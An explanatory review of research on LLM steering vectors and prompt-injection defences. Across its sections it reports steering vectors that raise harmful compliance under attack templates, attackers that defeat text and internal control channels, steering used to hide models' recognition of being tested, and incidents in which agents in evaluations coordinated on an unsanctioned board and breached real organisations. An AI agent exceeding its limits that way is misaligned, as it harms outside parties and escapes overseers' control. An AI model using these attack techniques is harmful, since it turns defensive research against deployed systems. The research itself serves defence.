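Engineers compute a steering vector from a limited set of examples but use it on a much wider range of inputs. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that researchers mostly test each steering method on datasets made for it, where it performs well. On other inputs, the effect can weaken, disappear or reverse, even when those inputs are of the same kind as the examples.

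### Inputs like the training examples

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of contrastive activation addition on each test question separately. They used 40 datasets, most of them sets of multiple-choice questions about a single trait, such as a desire for power or an interest in science. Each question has one answer that shows the trait and one that does not. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, the researchers subtracted the model's output score for the second answer from its score for the first, then fitted a straight line to the differences. They call the slope of this line steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

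Slopes varied widely within every dataset, for both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Some datasets had two clusters of slopes, one of them below zero, so few questions had a slope near the average.

Part of the spread came from the layout of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the trait answer was labelled A or B, to keep the letters from influencing the vector. The vectors still worked better when the trait answer had one letter rather than the other, and the better letter varied by dataset. Suppose that adding a vector moves the scores by 0.5 towards the trait answer and by 1 towards answer A. The shift is +1.5 when the trait answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. The average is +0.5, but on half of the questions the scores move away from the trait answer. Balanced training data doesn't prevent this, because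 later layers can still respond to the vector differently when the letters are swapped. The letters, and a similar effect of "Yes" and "No", explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

Steering meant to strengthen a trait can make it less likely without changing the model's answer. For example, if the trait answer leads by 3 and steering reduces its lead to 2, the model still chooses it.

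*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in tests of 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of the samples the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, and 50% is what a vector with random effects would give.

More training examples would not have solved this. Vectors for the same trait varied a great deal between random samples of 5 to 30 examples, but with 200 to 500 examples their cosine similarities were above 0.99, so adding more would barely have changed them. The vectors accurately estimated the average difference, but that average worked poorly for many inputs.

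### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

Braun and colleagues found two measures that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is how closely the difference within each pair of examples agrees in direction with the average difference across pairs. If the differences for two pairs are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, their average is $(3, 0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, the average is $(1, 0)$ and the similarity is 0.32. Datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction.

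The other measure is how well the vector's direction separates examples with the trait from examples without it. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages and rescaled the line so that the averages were 1 and −1. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, the groups hardly overlap at a standard deviation of 0.25, but at a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of the examples with the trait fall below zero, on the other group's side. Steering worked better on datasets with less overlap.

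An engineer can calculate both measures before steering anything, from the activations used to compute the vector. They help in choosing which traits to steer, but they describe a whole dataset and don't identify the inputs on which steering will have the opposite of the intended effect. The two measures correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence. All the results come from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

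In his thesis, Braun concludes that a single direction is too restrictive for behaviours that a model represents in a more complicated way. Suppose a trait corresponds to a difference of $(2, 0)$ in two thirds of contexts and $(-1, 0)$ in the rest. The average is $(1, 0)$, which points the wrong way in a third of contexts. This explanation fits the results, but the data could also cause poor agreement. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may be too small, be of low quality, or combine behaviours that the model represents separately.

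### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues then tested distribution shift by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They applied vectors computed with the ordinary prompt to questions with such a sentence in the user's message. They also computed vectors with a system message that encouraged the trait and applied them to user messages that discouraged it, and vice versa.

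Average steerability fell when the prompt changed, particularly for Qwen, and some vectors worked much worse than their original results suggested. Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the changed one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But rank correlation measures only whether the order stays the same. It would be 1 even if the new prompt halved the effect of every vector.

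Tan and colleagues measured how much of its effect a vector loses under a new prompt by comparing its slope with that of a vector computed for that prompt. If the old vector has a slope of 0.6 and the new one 1.2, the old vector retains half of the achievable effect. Vectors tended to retain less when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two prompts, but the correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Even a weak tendency is inconvenient, because engineers often want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

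Largely the same traits were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the traits, so it can be high even if steering is much weaker in one model.

### Other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies of these methods had used only a few models.

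Function vectors and task vectors are meant to condense worked examples into a vector, so that the model can do a task without examples in its prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector is the activation that a prompt with examples produces at one layer, and it replaces the activation at that layer for a new prompt.

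Da Silva and colleagues used 11 word-pair tasks, such as giving a country's capital or translating a word. For each model and task, they compared accuracy with a vector to accuracy with five examples in the prompt. If five examples give 80% accuracy and the vector gives 72%, the vector recovers 90% of the performance. The table shows the share of model-task combinations that passed each level of recovery.

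| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | 100% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. The tuned function vectors also use the best strength and number of attention heads. Tuning raised the share that recovered 90% of the performance from 20% to 52%, so many of the failures came from unsuitable settings. But the best settings varied so much between models and tasks that an engineer would have to search for them each time. Function vectors assume that a few heads carry the task, but on the capitals task in one Mistral model, the vector began to work only when it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total.

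The third method, DoLa, favours tokens to which the final layer gives a higher probability than an earlier layer would. It does not use a vector. The original study used only Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for Llama 1 and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. For the other eight models, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to five percentage points. On a second test, choosing factual continuations of news stories, Llama 1 improved again but Pythia got worse.

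DoLa did little to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in the models Da Silva and colleagues examined. It compares the final layer with an earlier one, on the assumption that factual knowledge develops gradually across the layers, but in these models the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer.

These results show that a steering method's success in one or two models is weak evidence that it will work in another. But none of the methods tested is contrastive activation addition, so the results don't measure how often vectors for traits fail in new models.

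### New tasks and several traits at once

A vector may also have to work on a different task from the one used to compute it. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing traits from replies to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping the text coherent, using a language model to judge both expression and coherence.

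Even on the original kind of question, some vectors had little effect or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone were among the most reliable traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the least. The researchers suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but a steering vector is applied at every token.

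They then applied the same vectors while the models wrote emails and summarized documents. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. However, the two settings used different judges and scoring scales, which may explain some of the changes.

Users may want several traits at once, such as a summary in a children's-book style with similes. Subbiah and colleagues tried five ways of combining two vectors on the original questions. The table shows how much trait expression fell on average compared with steering for one trait, and how coherent the text was, both on a 100-point scale.

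| Method | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

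Every method weakened the traits, and only equal-length averaging kept coherence above the researchers' threshold of 75. This method scales each vector to length 1, takes the mean and multiplies it by a fixed strength $\alpha$, so each of $n$ vectors contributes only $\alpha/n$. If the vectors are at right angles, the combined shift has length $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. With four such vectors, each trait gets a quarter of the strength it would have alone, and the combined shift is half as long as for a single trait. This fits a further experiment on emails and summaries, in which equal-length averaging gave more coherent text but weaker traits as the number of traits grew. Multiplying the strength by four would restore each trait's contribution, but the combined shift would then be twice as long as for a single trait, and longer shifts tend to damage the text.

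### Side effects on fluency and safety

Even a single steering vector makes the output repetitive or meaningless if it is too strong. The strength at which this happens varies between vectors, so McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) calibrated each vector separately in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. When they used one common setting instead, some vectors produced gibberish while others had too little effect.

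Steering can have unintended side effects even when the text stays fluent. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested whether vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness change how often models comply with harmful requests. Six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters received 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, both alone and inside two simple, previously published attack templates. A language model judged whether the replies were unsafe.

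Without an attack template, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe replies by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, increases often exceeded 30 points, and changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. One of the largest effects was in Qwen 2.5 14B, where steering towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a template, and to 80% with one.

A trait's name was a poor guide to how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards openness generally increased compliance, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards willingness to coordinate with other AI systems reduced it. Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Steering vectors that pointed partly against this direction tended to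 increase compliance, while those that pointed partly along it tended to reduce compliance.

For one of the attack templates, the vectors' cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in their effects in five of the six models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, when a vector's similarity was 0.1 lower, each unit of steering strength raised the rate of unsafe replies by about 18 more percentage points. The smallest model showed no such relation. The exact percentages are uncertain because Li and colleagues chose this template for the main analysis for having the clearest effect, and their statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

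If this overlap were the only cause, removing it from a vector should restore the original refusal rate. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew unsafe replies, first on average and then in the worst case.

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
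|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Steering | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Steering, refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Steering, learned correction | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Removing the refusal direction reversed 45% of the average increase in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only about 15% or less in the other two models. Similarity to this direction may therefore predict the harm well without being its main cause. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work showing that refusal depends on several independent directions.

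Their own method searches for a different direction to remove from the vector, aiming to preserve refusals of harmful requests while limiting changes in the trait's expression and any rise in refusals of harmless requests. The corrected vectors brought unsafe replies below the unsteered rate in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. The tests included three kinds of attack not used in training.

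In Llama, steering raised the rate of unsafe replies by 11 percentage points on average, and by more than 46 in the worst case. A developer who checked only the average would greatly underestimate how often an attacker could get unsafe replies by choosing the right conditions.

### Recovery while steering continues

Sometimes a model returns to the original question even while the steering vector is still being applied. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain 38 everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

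Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials. About half of these restarts, or 3.8% of steered trials, led to a better answer. The four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of trials. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that gradually drift back to the question. The study also includes only one model of this size, so the difference could come from its training rather than its size.

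Off-topic text alone can prompt a model to restart its answer, so a restart doesn't require the model to detect the steering vector in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic replies into new conversations and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. Steering made restarts less successful and reduced their rate to 2% to 3% in comparable trials.

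Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of steered continuations in 447 cases of recovery. The average score was 8.7 with no text to build on, 30.4 after a relevant passage as long as the text following the restart, and 54.5 for the model's own text after the restart. Recent relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from other processes inside the model.

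Some internal features contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 autoencoder features that responded differently to relevant and irrelevant replies. Zeroing these features reduced the share of trials with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not reduce the rate of successful recovery. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and the researchers do not claim to have found a mechanism dedicated to monitoring.

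Prompting can also make recovery more common. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track after going off topic, the share of trials with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such an instruction could help protect a model against harmful steering, but it could also weaken a vector that a developer adds for safety.

### Whether steering will weaken as models improve

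Steering is useful only within a range of strengths. If a vector is too weak, the model recovers from it, and if it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, predicts that this range will narrow as models get better at recovering, until no strength works.

The prediction matters for safety testing because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and developers may use steering to suppress this recognition. According to the post, such recognition went from its first signs to a serious obstacle for testers in a year and a half, and recovery from steering could develop at a similar pace.

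In a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes, the larger models had a narrower range of useful steering strengths. The author computed a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence, then used it to try to make the models call a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The author also asked five simple programming questions to measure the damage to other abilities. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left their programming largely intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. Two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, showed the same pattern.

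Several commenters objected that the method was too crude to support the prediction. The vector came from a single pair of words, and better vectors or steering at more layers might work in larger models. One commenter tested another steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and found no clear decline, but did not try larger ones. The author accepts that more sophisticated methods may keep working for longer, and notes that some already seem to work on the most advanced Claude models. Safety would then depend on researchers continuing to find better methods as models improve.

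The task may also have been unusually hard. Information about a specific fact may be spread over many layers, and larger models may have more ways to retrieve it. The author thinks the task's difficulty is the most likely reason steering was so hard, but still worries that it was harder in larger models. Suppressing a model's uncertain inference that it is being tested might be easier than overriding a well-learned fact.

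Other studies give mixed results on whether larger models are harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Ali and colleagues (2025) in which contrastive activation addition became less effective in larger models. But Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters. In the safety study by Li and colleagues, steering changed compliance with harmful requests more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. So a larger model may be harder to steer towards a false answer but still be vulnerable to a vector's side effects.

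## When other text competes with the signal

An added vector reaches the model regardless of what the text contains, but a written instruction is part of that text, and the rest may include conflicting instructions.

Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applications. The model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's résumé as one sequence of tokens. The applicant can write only the résumé, but the model may follow an instruction in it to give the top score. Researchers call this prompt injection. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from attempts to get past a model's safety training. The injected instruction can be harmless, such as a request to print "10", so teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent prompt injection.

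Older technology had the same weakness. Early telephone exchanges used a 2,600-hertz tone on the voice line to detect that a caller had hung up, so callers could play the tone themselves and get free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, where no sound on the voice line could imitate them. Databases had a similar problem when programs mixed commands and user data in one string. Chen and colleagues note that the most robust solution was again to supply the two separately.

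Chat models use special tokens to mark whether a message is from the developer (the system message), the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser. But these markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label. The network has no component that makes a system message outrank a web page, so the system message has only as much authority as the model learned to give it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this lack of a built-in ranking as the common explanation for prompt injection.

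### Training models to rank instructions

A model can be trained to give some sources of text priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools.

A model should follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with higher-ranking ones. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, the model should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when a user asks it to sell a car for one dollar. Wallace and colleagues created training data for both cases. For compatible instructions, they used a language model to split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained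 it to answer as if it hadn't seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it couldn't sensibly proceed.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" reports a 63% improvement in the model's defence against attempts to extract its system message. Robustness to jailbreaks, which try to get past safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the new training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

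A stricter rule would be to never follow instructions in lower-ranking text. Wallace and colleagues rejected this as a general solution because it would greatly damage the model's ability to follow instructions, but they applied it to web pages and to narrow tasks such as summarising. For other user messages, the model has to read the text and judge whether it conflicts with the system message, so whoever writes the text can influence the judgement.

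### Conflicts without an attacker

The ranking can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models ordinary writing tasks with two incompatible rules, one in the system message and one in the user message. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user message for fewer than five. The 1,200 tests combined 100 tasks with six kinds of conflict, with each rule tried in both places. A program checked which rule each reply followed.

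The table shows how often the models followed a rule given alone, and how often they followed only the higher-priority rule in a conflict. In the third column, the system message adds that the model must always follow its rule. In the last column, the prompt labels both rules and the user message states which one takes priority.

| Model | One rule alone | Rule in system message | With added emphasis | Labelled and ranked |
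|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

If a model followed single rules 90% of the time and chose at random between two conflicting rules, it would follow the system message's rule in 45% of tests. GPT-4o followed it about that often without added emphasis, and four of the models did so much less often. Part of the shortfall came from replies that satisfied neither rule, such as a text in two languages.

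The last column shows that the models could usually resolve the conflict when the text stated the priority explicitly. Stating the ranking in the user message worked at least as well as stating it in the system message, so the models responded more to the ranking's content than to its position. Developers can't rely on a stated ranking, because users can write their own.

All six models also favoured lower case over capitals and tended to leave out requested keywords, whichever rule had priority. At most a fifth of replies mentioned the conflict. When replies from the two GPT-4o models did mention it, they followed the lower-ranking rule less than 1% of the time, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the kind of training that Wallace and colleagues introduced.

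Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, but the gains were inconsistent. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The tests cover only rules about the form of a response in single exchanges, and models might handle safety rules differently. Still, a conflict over the number of sentences should be one of the easier ones for a model to handle correctly.

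More serious failures without an attacker have occurred in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. The "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (OpenAI, August 2026) examines an attack that OpenAI's own agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

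Castillo and colleagues cite such incidents as examples of unintentional misalignment arising from context. They link these incidents to "context momentum", a term from an Anthropic assessment for a conflict between the most likely next token and the one that best fits the model's intended behaviour. An agent's own earlier steps are part of its context, so a long run of steps towards a goal can make another such step likely even if an early instruction forbids it. But the incidents are weak evidence about written instructions in particular, because the test environments also failed to contain the agents.

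### Delimiters that the data cannot contain

The hierarchy assumes that the model can tell where one message ends and the next begins. If the data can contain the same markers as the prompt, whoever writes the data can make part of it look like a new instruction. StruQ, built by Chen and colleagues, prevents this with an ordinary program that runs before the model. The program receives the developer's prompt and the data separately, joins them with reserved tokens, and removes anything from the data that could disrupt this format.

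A model trained in the usual way might still follow instructions on the data side of the boundary. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Some training examples had instructions only in the prompt, while others also had an instruction in the data that the models were trained to ignore.

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the format and can write anything in the data but can't change the prompt. With the defence, attacks written by people succeeded less than 2% of the time on both Llama and Mistral models. Attacks written by another language model succeeded 9% of the time on Llama, down from 97% without the defence. When the attacker could also use the model's gradients to choose the text, the success rate was 58%, down from 97%. Training had included neither of the last two kinds of attack. The fine-tuned models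 lost little or none of their general usefulness, but the researchers describe the system as not yet fully secure.

If the filter works, the program can guarantee that no reserved token in the data reaches the model, but not what the model does with the remaining text. The 58% figure comes from attacks that left the boundary intact and still got the model to act on the data.

A model could avoid the problem by having no instructions to follow. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier defence, Jatmo, which fine-tunes a separate model for each task and reduces attack success to below 1%. This suits a program that only summarises reviews, but each new task needs another model.

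### Marking every token

A delimiter marks the boundary between the developer's text and other text only once, so later layers have to compute which side each token is on. With delimiters alone, the word "delete" starts with the same vector whether it comes from the developer or an email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the word a different starting vector in each case.

The method groups the entries of each data token's vector in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. If a token's vector contains the pair $(3, 1)$ when the token is in an instruction, that pair becomes $(-1, 3)$ when the token is in data. The rotation preserves the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them. It adds no parameters, and developers can apply it to a trained model and then fine-tune. The application decides which tokens to rotate, for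 example by treating all emails as data, so the wording of an email cannot change whether its tokens are rotated. The rotation is therefore a small control channel that only marks whether each token is an instruction or data.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, they placed an unrelated instruction in one or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction only when it appears among the instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with models that had only delimiters and a written explanation, and most models' usefulness changed little.

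The improvement against actual attacks was less even. The table gives average success rates for the six models. In the first four tests, the attacker writes the data the model processes, and in the last four, the attacker is the user. The averages for the last four come from the separate results for each model.

| Test | Delimiters only | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
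| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |
| TensorTrust | 45.2% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | 56.1% | 46.7% |
| Purple | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| RuLES | 72.1% | 72.1% |

ASIDE's effect also varied between models. On the out-of-distribution StruQ test, it lowered the attack success rate from 24.3% to 10.8% on Mistral 7B but raised it from 45.3% to 50.2% on Llama 2 7B.

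The rotation itself makes a trained ASIDE model less likely to carry out injected instructions. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words the unrotated vectors that instructions normally have, the model carried them out almost twice as often, even though the words and the weights were the same.

The form of the mark matters too. ASIDE rotates each data token, while an earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to it. In both methods, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the first layer. ASIDE also kept the two kinds of token more distinct in later layers, but ISE largely lost this advantage there and did not consistently improve separation scores.

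But marking a token as data doesn't force a network to treat it as data. Zverev and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that indicates an instruction. Injected words activated it 39% of the time when only delimiters marked the data, and 15% of the time with ASIDE. ASIDE's rotation always marks the injected words correctly as data, but the model still sometimes processes them as an instruction.

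ASIDE also requires each token's role to be labeled in advance, and its tests covered only single exchanges. An email program can label every email as data, but a chat user's message often combines a document with a request that has to count as an instruction. More rotations could represent more levels of authority, but Zverev and colleagues leave that for later work.

### A control channel from the start of training

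All of these methods adapt a model that first learned to predict text with no separate signal. Castillo and colleagues instead built the separation into pretraining. Their main model, MANCELLE-3B, has 3 billion parameters. One half, the decoder, reads and writes text like an ordinary language model, while the other half, the encoder, reads only control features. Every decoder layer can draw on the encoder through cross-attention, but the encoder receives no information from the decoder's text.

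The 65,536 candidate features came from a sparse autoencoder for another language model, Gemma 3 4B. Castillo and colleagues removed those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, then grouped features with similar descriptions. They kept the 844 groups that best covered the training text. A language model judged the quality of the original features, and its judgments matched the researchers' on about 80% of a sample of 150.

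Each training document was divided into segments of roughly 256 tokens, and the feature groups active in each segment were recorded. Before predicting a segment, the model receives up to 48 of the active groups as positive signals and up to 48 of the inactive ones as negative signals. This extends the tags for good and bad text to several hundred topics and styles, and lets the signal change within a document.

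To keep the model from relying on context alone, the researchers spliced documents together at 15% of segment boundaries. A page about baking might continue with a segment about tax law. The positive signals would describe the tax law, and the negative signals would mark features of the missing baking text that no longer apply. Splicing increased steering at full strength by 12.2% in a smaller version of the model, but it made no clear difference to how well the steering resisted opposing text.

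In normal use, the model predicts the signal for each new segment. To steer the model, a user replaces this prediction partly or wholly with requested features. These features can come from examples with and without the concept, or from a one-sentence description that a small trained network converts into features. At strength 0 the model uses only its own predictions, and at strength 6 it uses only the requested features.

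After pretraining, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million conversations. To teach it to follow unusual signals in conversation as well, they included 361,000 conversations in which another language model had written the reply around an arbitrary concept.

### Attackers who can write only text

As in *AxBench*, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the requested concept. Without an attack, MANCELLE-3B averaged 1.31 with signals derived from examples. Qwen 2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B, two stronger models trained on more than 20 times as much text, averaged 1.19 and 1.21 with ordinary prompts. These differences could be due to chance. But the stronger models wrote much more fluently, scoring 1.57 and 1.45 for fluency compared with 0.97 for MANCELLE-3B.

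Castillo and colleagues then added text to each instruction to try to remove the concept without spoiling the reply. The first of three attackers saw only the model's replies and had eight attempts to improve the text for each concept. The second had the same access, but was a language model trained for 40 steps against each concept. The third could use gradients to optimise four input vectors directly. The table also includes Pythia 2.8B, an older open model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same steered conversations, with the concept written in the prompt.

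| Model and signal | No attack | Eight attempts | Trained attacker | Input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, control channel | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on prompts | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3 3B, ordinary prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The unattacked scores are from the first test, and the unattacked scores in the other two tests were within 0.05 of them. After eight attempts, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its score, while prompts kept 26% on Qwen and 19% on SmolLM3. Against optimised vectors, MANCELLE-3B kept 81%.

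These percentages make the prompts look more robust than they were. Replies score about 0.3 without any steering, because they sometimes touch on the concept anyway. With ordinary prompts, the first attacker therefore removed nearly all of the added effect. MANCELLE-3B kept about nine tenths of the effect, with its score falling from about 1.06 to 0.96 above its unsteered level.

Resistance to attack depends heavily on training. After eight attempts, the fine-tuned Pythia model still had the highest score of the four, even though its signal shared a route with the attack. The trained attacker, however, broke 21 of the 47 concepts that Pythia had expressed clearly, compared with 2 of 37 on MANCELLE-3B. Castillo and colleagues count a concept as broken if its score falls by at least 0.5 without a similar loss of fluency. A developer who tested only the weaker attack could have concluded that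 fine-tuning on prompts was enough.

Castillo and colleagues describe the optimised vectors as an upper bound on what text can do. The results for ordinary prompts contradict this, since text reduced Qwen's score to 0.27 and vectors reduced it only to 0.56. The optimiser controlled only four vectors, while the trained attacker wrote 64 tokens. The vectors also had to work on instructions that weren't used to optimise them, while the text attackers practised on the test instructions. Text might therefore still push MANCELLE-3B's score below 1.06.

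The tests also show little about signals that the model predicts for itself. They ran the attacks at strength 6, where the requested features replace the model's predictions, so opposing text could change how the decoder responded to the signal but apparently not the signal itself. At lower strengths, the model derives part of the signal from the text, so an attacker might change that part by adding text. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such an attack to need access to the model's internals. Lower strengths also steer much less, with a concept score of 0.37 at strength 3.

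### Attackers who can write to internal vectors

Text cannot enter the encoder, but the decoder has other internal entry points. Each token in MANCELLE-3B has 15 vectors. One enters at the bottom of the network like an ordinary token vector, and the other 14, called value embeddings, enter the attention step at every second layer. The comparison models have no value embeddings. In the main test, Castillo and colleagues let the attacker choose only the first vector and calculated the other 14 from it.

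When the attacker could set all 15 vectors, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, close to that of an unsteered reply. The value embeddings caused the drop, since setting only those 14 lowered the score as much, while setting only the first vector left 77% of it. More than a third of the numbers in the optimised value embeddings lay outside the range found in real tokens, so an attacker who can write only text can't supply those values. When the attacker was limited to mixtures of real tokens, the model kept 91% of its score.

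The control channel also gave no special protection against an attacker who subtracts the concept's direction from the residual stream. When the direction was computed as an average difference, an attack that preserved at least 80% of the reply's fluency could remove 39% of the concept score for MANCELLE-3B and between 51% and 65% for steering vectors built from the same kind of difference. For ordinary prompts, it could remove only 11% on Qwen and 16% on SmolLM3. The control channel was therefore more vulnerable than prompting to this attack, although it had resisted opposing text best.

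### A matched comparison at 400 million parameters

MANCELLE-3B differs from the other models in its training data as well as its design. For a closer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained a smaller version with 412 million parameters and an ordinary decoder with 399 million. They trained both on the same source documents and fine-tuning conversations, for the same number of steps. After each attack on the input, the version with a control channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept, while the ordinary decoder scored no higher than 0.83 with any steering method.

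This shows a large advantage in steering, but not in resistance to attack. The two models kept similar shares of their original scores under attack, and the ordinary model started much lower, so its score had less room to fall.

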